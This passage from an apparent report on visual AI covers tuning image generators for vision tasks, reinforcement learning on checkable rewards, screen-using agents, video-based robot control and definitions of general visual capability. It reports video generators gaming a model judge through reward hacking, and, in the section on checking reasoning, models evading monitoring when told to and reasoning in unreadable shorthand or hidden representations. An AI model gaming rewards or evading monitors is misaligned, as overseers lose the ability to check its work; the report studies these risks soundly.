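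Jadon and colleagues used 2.1 million training pairs and trained their models on 19.2 million examples, counting repeats. About 70% of those examples were vision tasks. The training took days on a few dozen processors at most, which is modest compared with training a generator from scratch. But it used much more vision data than a "very low ratio" suggests.

A model that scores poorly before tuning may already understand the picture but draw its answer in the wrong form. Jadon and colleagues separated errors of form from errors of understanding on Cityscapes by ignoring the colours the larger FLUX model had chosen and giving each region it drew the class that best matched the truth. This raised the score of an early version of the model from 51.1 to 83.6. By late in training, the score with the model's own colours had risen to 68.1, but the corrected score had risen only to 85.9. The later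 training therefore mostly taught the model to use the right colours for regions it could already find. However, even the early version had seen 2.4 million examples, so the model may have learned to find the regions earlier in training.

Tuning may unlock some abilities a model already has and teach it others. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) tested three image editors without tuning and found that all three could recover which parts of a scene are nearer. In Jadon and colleagues' comparison, one of these editors, Qwen-Image-Edit, had an average error of 20.5° on surface normals in indoor photographs, close to the 19.9° of the larger tuned FLUX model. On Cityscapes, the same untuned editor scored 25.7, even though the testers told it which classes were in each picture. The tuned model scored 65.6 in a single attempt without that information.

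*Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026) reports more favorable results for untuned editors, one of which came close to specialists across 25 tasks, with gaps on some. Cityscapes is evidently one of the larger gaps, since the same system scored 24.3 there.

Jadon and colleagues trained small add-on modules for the 4-billion-parameter FLUX model while keeping its original parameters frozen. The modules worked as well as retraining the whole network for depth and surface normals, but scored about 12 points lower for colouring scenes by class. This again suggests that the generator already had most of what it needed for geometry but had more to learn about dividing a scene into named classes.

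A better experiment would first measure the untuned Nano Banana Pro on every benchmark, with the best prompts the researchers could find and the same helpers as Vision Banana. They would then tune separate copies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. If the score jumped after the first few hundred and then levelled off, the tuning had probably unlocked an existing ability. A steady rise with more data would suggest that the tuning had taught the model a new ability. They should also leave one task, such as depth estimation, out of the tuning. If learning to outline objects improved depth estimates as well, the model must already have had some knowledge of depth that it had not been using. None of these studies reports this full set of tests.

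### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Instruction tuning shows a model the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning suits visual tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a maze route, a count or the position of an object.

A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

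Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Suppose a video generator makes eight videos of a maze, and the two that reach the goal legally earn 1 while the rest earn 0. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that maze.

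With an all-or-nothing reward, this method depends on the model succeeding occasionally. A model that solves 14% of mazes per attempt will fail all eight attempts 30% of the time, but one that solves 1% will fail all eight 92% of the time, which wastes most of the computation. So reinforcement learning of this kind is better at making a weak ability reliable than at creating one from nothing. A reward for partial progress eases this limitation, because the attempts then differ in score even when none succeeds.

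*Wan-R1* (2026) applied GRPO to video generators. For mazes, its reward measures how closely the path in the video matches a correct path. The study reports significant improvements that generalized across levels of difficulty, visual textures and types of maze, without reducing video quality or variety. It also trained a model to plan a robot's route to a named target without a map, using a different reward that compares numerical representations of the videos. That model improved on Target-Bench, a test of such planning. The results are encouraging for navigation, but the gains from maze training were reported only on mazes, and the robot task needed its own reward.

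*Wan-R1* also warns against using a vision-language model to judge the videos. Video generators can learn to exploit such a judge, raising their scores without getting better at the task, which is known as reward hacking. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise calculates rewards from the rules of the task. It argues that ordinary video training teaches a model to imitate examples and doesn't reliably produce sequences that obey the rules. This fits the many generated videos in which a marker passes through a wall, a mistake that a rule-based reward can penalise.

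The method requires checkable answers. Mazes, counting and outlining objects are easy to score. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether a cup fell believably or whether an edited photograph looks natural. Developers can therefore extend this training quickly to some visual tasks but only slowly to others.

Seg-Zero is a 2025 system made by applying reinforcement learning to the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Gabeur and colleagues' comparison, it scored 62.6 on ReasonSeg without having trained on that benchmark, while LISA, a larger model that had trained on it, scored 65.0. Seg-Zero's skill evidently carried over to new questions, though these were still about outlining objects. The comparison has no score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before the training, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

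### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

So far, vision-specific training has mostly added individual skills, each of which generalizes somewhat beyond its training examples. Even within a single task, that generalization can be limited. Jadon and colleagues trained a second version of their larger model on a wider mix of data, including training pictures from several of the benchmarks.

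| Test | Narrower training mix | Wider training mix | Did the wider mix include this benchmark's training pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface normals, NYUv2 (error) | 19.9° | 13.5° | Yes |
| Surface normals, DIODE indoor (error) | 20.5° | 11.4° | Yes |
| Surface normals, ScanNet (error) | 19.1° | 19.9° | Yes |
| Surface normals, iBims-1 (error) | 16.7° | 17.2° | No |
| Surface normals, Sintel (error) | 29.9° | 28.6° | No |
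| Depth, ETH3D (share within a factor of 1.25) | 98.2% | 98.3% | No |
| Depth, KITTI (share within a factor of 1.25) | 95.3% | 83.2% | No |

The two large improvements were both on benchmarks whose own pictures were in the wider mix. On the four benchmarks that were not in it, the model improved slightly on two, got slightly worse on one and lost 12 points on KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, even though the wider mix included a simulated version of KITTI. The researchers changed other parts of the training at the same time, so the extra pictures may not explain every difference. Still, a model that had become better at geometry in general should not have got so much worse on KITTI.

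A narrowly trained model can also score well by learning a fixed pattern instead of a general skill. In another of Jadon and colleagues' experiments, one model trained with a fixed colour for each class, such as blue for cars. It scored 53.9 on Cityscapes with those colours and 7.1 when the prompt assigned new ones. A model that trained with random colours scored 51.0 on new assignments. Varying the training examples can therefore matter more than adding to them.

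There is some evidence that the tuning transfers more broadly. Jadon and colleagues used their models' internal representations for tasks that were not part of the tuning. One was to find the main object in a photograph without being told what to look for. The smaller model located it correctly in 39.3% of photographs before tuning and 47.6% afterwards, and the larger one improved from 52.5% to 56.3%. Both also became better at matching the same point across two pictures. The tuning had therefore improved how the models represent a scene as well as how they present answers. But these tasks are closely related to outlining and geometry, and the researchers needed separate programs to extract the answers, which a user could not have obtained by giving the model an instruction.

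Vision Banana did follow instructions successfully in a few examples. When asked to outline only the crescent-shaped croissants on a tray, it left out the others, although its training for that task had not included such detailed descriptions. It had learned to follow such descriptions in a different outlining task and apparently combined the two skills. Gabeur and colleagues selected these examples and don't report how often such combinations fail.

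Qwen3.8-27B's large gain on BabyVision, with little improvement on real-world scenes, fits the same pattern, though it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

The most useful test would use tasks that have little in common with the training. Researchers could tune a generator to outline objects and estimate depth, then measure whether it gets better at solving mazes, counting or predicting collisions. Gabeur and colleagues expect that training on a wider variety of tasks might produce such transfer, as it did in language models, but they list this as future work.

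## How might larger investment in vision change what models do?

If developers put much more data, computing power and staff into vision, their models would probably examine pictures more actively, do more computer work by reading the screen and control more kinds of robot. Early versions of all three behaviours already exist. Any estimate of how much extra investment would improve them is conjecture, because developers have improved their models' vision and general abilities at the same time, making the two effects hard to separate.

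Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to remove most of the visual weaknesses, and they draw a parallel with audio. In October 2025, voice models from the startup Sesame AI still far outperformed those of the largest AI companies, which suggests that the large companies had other priorities, not that the problem was especially hard. Yuki Asano is less confident about scale. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, he points out that developers train today's visual models once and then release them in a fixed form, so the models don't learn from what they see afterwards. He thinks larger models trained in the current way will not solve this. If he is right, more money would improve perception but would not produce a model that learns about a particular kitchen or factory over time.

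### Reasoning with images

A basic vision-language model receives a picture once and then reasons in text. Some newer models can also manipulate the picture while they reason. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes models that crop part of a picture, highlight an object, draw an extra line on a geometry figure, or generate an image of what might happen next.

Suppose a user asks a model for the date on a receipt in a photo of a kitchen counter. The model requests a crop around the receipt. A program cuts that area from the original file, enlarges it and returns it as a new image. The model then answers or requests another crop. This recovers detail that the encoder would otherwise average away. With Gemma 3, for example, when a crop 224 pixels wide is enlarged to the encoder's full 896 pixels, each token covers 14 by 14 pixels of the original picture instead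 of 56 by 56.

Several open models already work this way. *What, Whether and How?* (2026) collected 7,558 records of such reasoning from four of them to study their errors. But more cropping does not necessarily improve reasoning. *S1-VL* (2026) warns that the training data often contain redundant operations and intermediate images that add no information. A model trained on such examples may learn to crop whether or not a closer view is useful.

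GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, did something similar with a physical camera. When researchers connected it to real robots for *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), it deliberately moved the camera to get the views it needed for its next actions. Unlike cropping, which can only recover detail already in the file, moving a camera can also reveal what was hidden behind another object.

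### Working from the screen

An agent can operate software through a text interface, by sending written commands and reading the replies, or through the screen, by viewing screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. Better vision makes it practical for agents to use programs that have no text interface.

Agents have clearly become better at using computers, judging by the rise in OSWorld-Verified scores. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also claims a new frontier in computer and browser use, but the company is assessing its own product.

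Agents are much less certain to use screens where a text interface is available, because written commands are exact and clicks can miss. Khoja and Hiscott also note that GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading and writing but slower at some tasks on a computer. Strong models may even tend to turn an unfamiliar environment into symbols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra represented the mechanics of new games as logical rules and, on 96% of levels, needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Agents will therefore probably use the screen mainly for software they cannot reach any other way.

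Agents that can operate software by looking at the screen would still be a significant change. Many companies have old programs that only a person at a screen can operate, and an agent could take over that work without anyone rewriting the software. Companies would also lose an accidental safeguard, since they could no longer assume that an agent can't use a program because it has no text interface.

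### Revealing more than a photograph's owner intended

Better vision would probably also let models infer more from a photograph than its owner meant to reveal, such as where it was taken. The evidence is indirect. In Vohra and Xu's tests, tiling helped Claude and Gemini models with small objects, and it could also help models read an envelope on a kitchen counter or a shop sign outside the window. Services that shrink large photographs may currently hide some of these details, but a model that can crop the original file would recover them.

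A model could also infer location from clues that contain no text, such as the style of a power socket, the plants in a garden or the angle of the sunlight. Combining these clues would require broad knowledge as well as accurate vision, so part of any improvement would come from general training. A test could use unpublished photographs with the location data removed, and compare the model's error in kilometres with that of people who are good at the task. Repeating the test with all visible text blurred would show how much the model depended on reading.

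Removing location data from a file leaves the clues in the picture itself. If models get better at using those clues to work out where a photograph was taken, as expected, people who share photographs would have to consider the whole background, including details too small for them to notice.

### Planning robot actions with video

The most detailed evidence of a change in behaviour comes from robotics. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) describes DreamZero, a robot controller built from Wan 2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters. DreamZero takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, then generates a short video of what should happen next, together with the motor commands. Each plan covers 1.6 seconds on the study's two-armed robot. After the robot moves, real camera images replace the generated ones so that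 errors in the video do not accumulate, and the process repeats.

Ye and colleagues write the task as a product of two probabilities:

P(video, actions | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(actions | past, video)

Controlling the robot involves predicting what the camera will see if the task goes well, then working out which movements would produce that video. A video generator has already learned much of the first part from ordinary videos, so it mainly needs the robot recordings to learn what this robot looks like in motion and which commands cause each movement.

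DreamZero trained on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. The tests used new places and objects. On ten tasks of a kind it had trained on, DreamZero made 62.2% of the possible progress on average, compared with 27.4% for the best rival built on a vision-language model. On ten tasks absent from the training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. The rivals had also trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots, so DreamZero's lead is unlikely to come from having more robot data.

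These scores give credit for partly finished tasks, so they make DreamZero look more dependable than it is. On a second, single-arm robot, the researchers also counted complete successes. DreamZero made 49% of the possible progress on new tasks but finished only 22.5% of them, while two competing models finished 12.5% and 7.5%.

Two further results suggest that investment in video would help. Larger video generators produced better predictions and better robot actions. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, raised progress on new tasks by more than 42% relative to the score without it, even though the videos contained no motor commands. Video of people doing things is far easier to collect than recordings of robots, so it could make new skills easier to teach.

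Other systems keep the video planner separate from the robot's controller. The model in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) generates a video of a task, and a robot arm or robotic hand then carries out the task. In *Entangle* (2026), a robot followed a video from the commercial generator Seedance, pushing a pen holder forward with one hand and gathering three pens with the other. This was a single demonstration, but nobody had to record a person doing the task first.

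However, a video generator may not be necessary. NVIDIA researchers connected GPT-6 Astra to a simulated robot without training the model on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports the results below for RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects.

| Controller | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task | Time per decision |
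|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in a continuous coding session | 74.8% | $36.40 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot directly | 66.3% | $1.96 | 18.6 seconds |
| Best specialist on the public leaderboard | 51.0% | – | – |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | – | Milliseconds |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | – | Milliseconds |

The 51.0% comes from the leaderboard, not NVIDIA's own tests, so that comparison is less exact. Astra's lead is still large, but a robot that pauses for 18.6 seconds before each decision is too slow for tasks such as catching a falling cup.

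*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports similar results. Astra often detected a failed action and tried something else, and on one simulated benchmark its success rate roughly tripled when the researchers allowed ten times as many steps. On real robots, safety limits and mechanical wear made so many extra attempts impractical. Astra did well at picking objects up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It also sometimes failed to track changes it had caused, such as a refrigerator it had left open.

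These results change the case for investing in video. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI's researchers began the year expecting to build robotics on models such as Sora, its video generator. They then found that general models could control robots directly, and the company moved its robotics researchers into its main research team. General models currently seem better at working out what to do, while smaller robot models are much faster at carrying it out. Results improved substantially when Astra, a general model, reviewed and corrected the movements proposed by π0.5, a smaller robot model, before the robot made them, but the frequent reviews were expensive.

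### Can people still check the reasoning?

Developers read a model's written reasoning to find mistakes and signs of misbehaviour, but this check is imperfect. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring when testers told them to. The reasoning may also be hard to follow, since Astra developed its own shorthand while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. Reasoning with images could make checking easier or harder, depending on what the model records.

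A real crop is useful evidence because a person can check the model's answer against it, for example by reading the date on a receipt. But the crop does not prove that the model used it, especially if training has led the model to crop images routinely. A tester can check this by replacing the crop with a blank image and running the rest of the reasoning again. If the answer rarely changes over many such trials, the crops probably had little influence.

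*Thinking Without Images* (2026) proposes a method that would make such evidence harder to interpret. The model names a region of an image and describes in words what a closer look would reveal, without any program cropping or enlarging it. The description may be correct, because the model's internal representation can contain details that it would not otherwise mention. But a person reading the record could easily mistake an imagined close-up for a real one. Developers who use this method should label such passages as imagined.

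*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) takes another approach, in which the model does its visual reasoning in hidden representations (lists of numbers inside the network) and produces no readable record of it. The aim is to avoid external tools, which take extra computation and can only perform operations that somebody has built into them. Researchers with access to the network can still extract some information from these numbers, as Shahgir and colleagues did with the nameless squiggles, but ordinary users of a commercial service cannot.

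Generated frames seem to be the easiest form of reasoning to inspect. Anyone can see a marker go through a wall or a robot reach for the wrong cup, and a program can detect some of these errors. DreamZero provides good evidence for this, as Ye and colleagues found that most of its failures began with a mistake in the generated video, which the robot then faithfully carried out. A monitor could in principle reject a bad video before the robot moves, but it would have to be a program, because DreamZero produces about seven plans a second, too many for a person to review.

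But the frames may not show how the model reached its answer. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) argues that video generators reason across the steps of noise removal, working on all the frames at once, and mostly settle on a conclusion in the middle steps. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) also links the reasoning to noise removal, during which the model keeps and refines uncertain possibilities. A finished video may therefore show a marker moving along one route even though the model considered another and dropped it in an earlier step.

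Researchers disagree about how often models reconsider. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* describes models correcting their own errors as they remove noise, whereas He and colleagues found that models very rarely do this. Either way, someone checking the reasoning would learn more from the half-finished videos than from the finished one.

Making a model faster can also weaken the connection between its video frames and its actions. DreamZero originally took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The fastest version takes 0.15 seconds, partly because it removes noise in one step instead of several. To make this possible, the researchers trained it to choose precise actions while the video was, on average, only 12.5% picture and the rest noise. The robot can therefore act before there is a clear video to inspect.

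Generated frames therefore show what a robot is about to do more reliably than they show why. They are most reliable when a separate controller receives its plan only through the video, because instructions missing from the frames then can't reach the robot. DreamZero generates video and actions with the same network, so its actions could depend on information that never appears in the video. Researchers could test this by altering the generated video and checking whether the robot's movements change to match.

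### Does visual training help or harm text ability?

More visual training could harm a model's text ability, because it changes parameters that the model also uses for language and takes computing power that the developer could have spent on text. It could also help, for example by teaching the model about shapes and physical events that people seldom describe in words.

Moonshot AI claims that training Kimi K2.5 on text and images together improved both abilities. This is encouraging, but the company was assessing its own model. Human raters found little change in Vision Banana's drawing after the tuning, which also suggests that the harm is avoidable. But their ratings are weak evidence about writing or mathematics, and a text model would probably also need to keep its original data in the training mix.

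Developers can avoid the risk altogether by training an add-on module and leaving the original parameters frozen, because switching the module off restores the original model. But the resulting vision may be weaker, as Jadon and colleagues found for colouring scenes by class.

A proper test would further train three copies of the same language model, one on additional text, one on the same text plus images, and one on a mix in which images replace half of that text. It would then evaluate all three on the same text-only benchmarks. Comparing the second copy with the first would show whether images interfere with language when the amount of text stays the same. Comparing the third with the first would show how much language ability a developer gives up by using part of a fixed training budget for vision.

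### Who would pay for better vision?

Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve the vision needed for office work. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive told staff in March to pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. Agents that can operate a customer's existing software fit that plan. Robotics offers a larger but more distant market. According to Shao, OpenAI is developing its own humanoid robot and aims to demonstrate it publicly in 2027.

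Video generation has been harder to justify as a business. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (September 2025) described such systems as critical for training models that understand the physical world, but on 24 March 2026 the company announced that it would close Sora. The website and app shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the date outside software would lose access.

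OpenAI shut down its Sora video app mainly because of the demand for computing power. The company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora's downloads had fallen 45% by January. Sora had also drawn complaints about unauthorised videos of public figures, and closing it reduced OpenAI's legal risks before a possible stock market listing. Disney's planned deal to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI also ended.

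Sora's closure shows that a popular video product can cost more than a company is willing to pay, but not that video research has stopped. OpenAI said at the time that the Sora team would continue to work on simulating the world for robotics. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that xAI and Google continued to work on video, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) describes reported talks in October about letting a film startup use the model. Video can also become much cheaper for particular purposes. Better software, newer chips and the shorter noise removal made DreamZero 38 times faster.

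Commercial incentives favour some visual skills over others. The ability to read screens and documents already attracts business customers, and a company can justify work on depth, contact and movement if it expects to sell robots. Few customers will pay for a model that solves mazes or counts blocks in a drawing, so those skills will probably improve mainly as a by-product of other training or because a developer wants a better benchmark score.

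## What would count as arrival, and by which route might it come?

The arrival date of general visual capability depends heavily on how the capability is defined. The August 2026 white paper by Kataoka and colleagues contains ten statements by vision researchers, who do not share a definition. Geirhos calls Veo 3 a "version 1.0" of a general visual model, so in his view a first, weak version arrived in 2025. Asano thinks today's strongest systems lack the generality that matters because they stop learning after their developers have trained them. Two people could therefore agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether the capability has begun to arrive.

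### What researchers expect of a general visual model

Geirhos judges a model by the tasks it can solve without being trained for each one. He expects scaled-up video generators to solve a broad range of visual tasks this way, mainly because generating a scene is too hard to do with the shortcuts that work for labelling. Most other visual tasks can also be expressed as video, since a photograph is a one-frame video and a model can draw an outline or a maze route in further frames. He adds that Google trained Veo 3 for entertainment. If broad visual skills appeared as a by-product, a company that aimed for them could probably do better.

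However, a model trained on a hard task may not learn everything the task involves. Video is mostly surfaces, light and smooth motion, so a generator can do well in training while still getting the occasional collision wrong, as the generators of 2026 do.

Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu make a related objection in the white paper. A convincing generated video of a falling cup shows that the model has learned how falling cups look, but not that it represents mass, contact or friction. They want a visual system to recover the objects in a scene, their physical properties and the relations between them. A system that recovers a mug's shape and material can answer questions that weren't posed in training, such as what happens if the table tilts. If it has only learned how mugs usually look, it may answer some of these questions correctly, but there is no particular reason to expect it to. Wu and Wu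 leave open whether enough training on pixels would eventually produce such knowledge.

Two studies have looked inside video generators using probes, which are small programs trained to read a quantity from a model's internal numbers. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues gave three open generators simulated videos of rolling, colliding and thrown objects. Probes could read speed, momentum and the strength of gravity from the models' internal numbers. Gravity was much easier to read there than from the compressed video the models received, so the models must have computed it. The researchers could also change which way a ball rolled by adding the numbers for a different direction to a model's internal state.

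Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that probes could also tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, with 81% accuracy for a small version of Wan. But the layers where this distinction was easiest to read were not the ones where damage most affected the generated videos. They caution that being able to read a quantity from a model doesn't prove that the model represents a physical law.

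These results weaken the falling-cup objection without answering it. The generators represent some physics, but their mistakes with collisions suggest that they don't use it reliably. The next test should target the properties Wu and Wu name. For example, researchers could look for an internal direction that represents friction, increase it, and check whether a sliding cup stops sooner while everything else in the video stays the same.

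Asano's definition would exclude even a video generator that passed this test, unless it kept learning. He makes a strong practical argument that a household robot will meet appliances and habits that weren't in any training data, and that the current remedy is to collect more data and retrain. He wants a system that learns without labels from what it sees, in the order it sees it, using about as much power as a light bulb. In a footnote, though, he calls scaling up video generators a reasonable bet for reaching a practical definition of visual general intelligence. He and Geirhos therefore disagree more about what should count as visual general intelligence than about what video generators will be able to do.

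Yilun Du's central test is whether vision lets a robot act reliably in the physical world. Acting exposes errors that a picture test can miss. It also provides information, because a robot can look behind an object or push it to find out whether it is stable. Du cites a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which pairs of kittens saw nearly the same things, but only one kitten in each pair controlled its view by moving. Only the kittens that moved themselves developed normal visually guided behaviour.

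The evidence from kittens is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a machine needs a body to learn to see. Robot tests also measure more than vision. A robot can interpret a scene perfectly and still drop a cup because its gripper is poor. Ramanan notes that some robots handle objects skilfully by touch alone, so a robot can also succeed with little vision. Du's test is good for deciding whether to buy a robot, but it would probably date the arrival of general visual capability too late.

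Zhuang Liu would ask whether a system can choose when and where to look, and in how much detail. A kitchen scene contains far more information than any one task requires. Processing it all in fine detail wastes computation, but a coarse pass may miss something important, such as the date on a receipt. Vision also has no ready-made units like words, which divide language in ways people found useful. This is one reason Liu thinks some visual abilities could take 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective compute as language training. He also points out that current systems depend on a person to choose and upload a picture, which a robot or laboratory assistant cannot rely on.

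Liu's criterion is easy to measure. A tester could give a model a very large photograph, let it choose ten close-ups, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy when the ten close-ups are random. Models that crop pictures while reasoning already have an early form of this skill, and so does GPT-6 Astra, which moves a robot's camera to get a better view.

David Fouhey's definition adds a limit on training. He asks for human-level understanding without an unreasonable amount of supervision for each task, and he counts raw data and simulations as supervision. A company that built a simulator for every skill on the test could therefore meet Geirhos's standard but fail Fouhey's.

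### The case for vision-language models

None of the ten statements makes vision-language models its main proposal, although the white paper's introduction calls them one of the central directions for the field. The case for them is strong because they can already follow complicated instructions, make plans and write programs, and mainly need better vision. A video generator would need to improve at following instructions, planning and programming.

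Recent results support this argument. Coding agents scored far higher than video generators on the puzzles of VBVR-Pro-Bench, and GPT-6 Astra, without any robot training, controlled simulated robots better than specialist models.

Wu and Wu give another reason, although they are arguing for physical structure, not for language models. Much of a scene's structure can be written as a program, with one part for each object and limits on how far each joint turns. Language models are good at writing programs, and they can run one, compare the resulting picture with a photograph of the scene, and correct the mistakes. Wu and Wu say that coding agents already produce jointed 3D objects in hundreds of categories, but warn that these agents rely heavily on tools people have given them and on what language models know about everyday objects, and that they get worse as this help is removed.

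The main argument against this route is that text leaves out much of the visual world. Wu and Wu give the examples of how a particular pushchair folds and how dough responds to a rolling pin. A model trained mostly on text may learn little about such things, however good its encoder is. But this is a reason to train on more video, which developers of vision-language models can also do.

Kataoka and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell whether such a model's abilities come from vision or from language. This matters to researchers who want to know whether intelligence can emerge from vision alone, but much less for judging when general visual capability has arrived, because a model that solves new visual tasks has the capability wherever it came from.

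### Pixels or abstract representations?

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts abstract representations instead of pixels. The best-known example is a model from Meta, where LeCun then worked. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes it, argues that a model trained to generate video must account for details nobody can predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A model that predicts representations can ignore the grass and focus on the path of a ball.

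During training, a program hides parts of a video. An encoder E turns the visible part x into lists of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the lists for the hidden parts. Training reduces the error

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where y is the complete video, Δ marks the positions of the hidden parts, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Without some such precaution, the encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same representation, a failure called collapse. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that JEPA models can still collapse, though they are less prone to it than earlier methods.

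Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To choose a movement, the system encodes the current camera image and a photograph of the goal. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the representation that would follow each one, and refines the most promising over several rounds. The robot makes the best movement, then the system repeats the process.

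In two laboratories that were not in the training data, a robot planning with V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, to plan in the same way. They compared the two models in one laboratory, where Cosmos never completed either task. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many options.

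This result clearly favored abstract prediction in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about today's generators. DreamZero plans much faster than Cosmos did, partly because it generates a single video instead of comparing many possible futures. V-JEPA 2 also had help that the success rates don't reflect. The researchers gave it photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, and tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

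*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compares four video encoders more evenly by giving them the same planner in a simulated robot environment. When the camera images were degraded or partly covered, the newer V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 attempts, while VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, completed one. The comparison is still limited, because VideoMAEv2 is not a large video generator and the models were trained on different data. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites another study's claim that prediction, rather than pixel reconstruction, makes a model's representations useful for action.

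Probes let us compare V-JEPA directly with true generators. The first row of the table shows results from Esmati and colleagues, and the other rows show results from *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026). All the tests involve telling possible events from impossible ones, but they are scored differently. A simple probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, while a stronger probe can also compare different moments in the video.

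| Test | Probe | Blind guessing | Video generator | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys and InfLevel | Simple | 50% | 81% (Wan) | 71% |
| IntPhys 2 | Simple | 17% | 50% (LTX-Video) | 48% |
| IntPhys 2 | Stronger | 17% | 48% (LTX-Video) | 66% |
| Minimal Video Pairs | Simple | 25% | 50% (LTX-Video) | 48% |
| Minimal Video Pairs | Stronger | 25% | 83% (LTX-Video) | 95% |

The generators match or beat V-JEPA with simple probes, but V-JEPA does better with stronger ones. The stronger probes are probably the better guide for robotics, because a robot's planner is itself a network that can compare moments in time. But Punzo and colleagues warn against a simple ranking of training methods, since the models also differ in size and training data.

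One risk of predicting representations is that the encoder may discard something a task depends on. For example, an encoder that ignores blades of grass might also ignore a hairline crack in a glass. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues formally that better prediction of representations doesn't prove that they preserve the distinctions needed to reach a goal.

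Ramanan bets that generators will make JEPA unnecessary, partly because the industry invests so much in them. The two approaches may instead merge. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses abstract prediction to make generated videos more physically plausible, and *VR-JEPA* (2026) uses it to guide a video generator through visual problems. A merger would make sense because V-JEPA cannot draw or write an answer. Assran and colleagues had to connect it to a language model before it could answer questions about videos. Abstract prediction alone looks more like a component of a general visual model than a complete route to one.

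### Four thresholds that testers could check

The four tests below turn the rival definitions into observations that could settle an argument. The pass marks are partly arbitrary, but fixing them in advance would stop people from moving them later.

| Threshold | Possible pass mark | Closest results |
|---|---|---|
| Solving unseen visual puzzles | Match the average adult on 20 new kinds of puzzle, in one attempt | BabyVision, with public puzzles: 65.7% from the picture alone and 90.5% with Python, against 94.1% for adults |
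| Replacing specialist models | Come within 5% of the best specialist's score on 16 of 20 common tasks, at no more than ten times the cost | Vision Banana rivals some specialists, but it trained on the same kinds of task and needs far more computation |
| Acting in unfamiliar rooms | Complete 95% of household tasks in homes absent from the training data | DreamZero finished 22.5% of new tasks on a single-arm robot |
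| Learning after release | Learn a home from a week of video, without retraining by the developer or loss of old skills | Early research systems that improve from a robot's own attempts |

Models are closest to the first threshold, at least when they can use Python, and much further from the last two. Forecasters who disagree about when general visual capability will arrive may simply have different thresholds in mind.

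For the first threshold, the kinds of puzzle must be new, because developers can train on anything that resembles BabyVision. Half of them should use photographs, where a program that traces clean lines is less useful. Vision-language models are the most likely to reach this threshold first. If they reached the adult level on public puzzles but scored 30 points lower on new kinds, it would suggest that their developers were teaching them one type of puzzle at a time, which would count against the idea that these models only need better sight.

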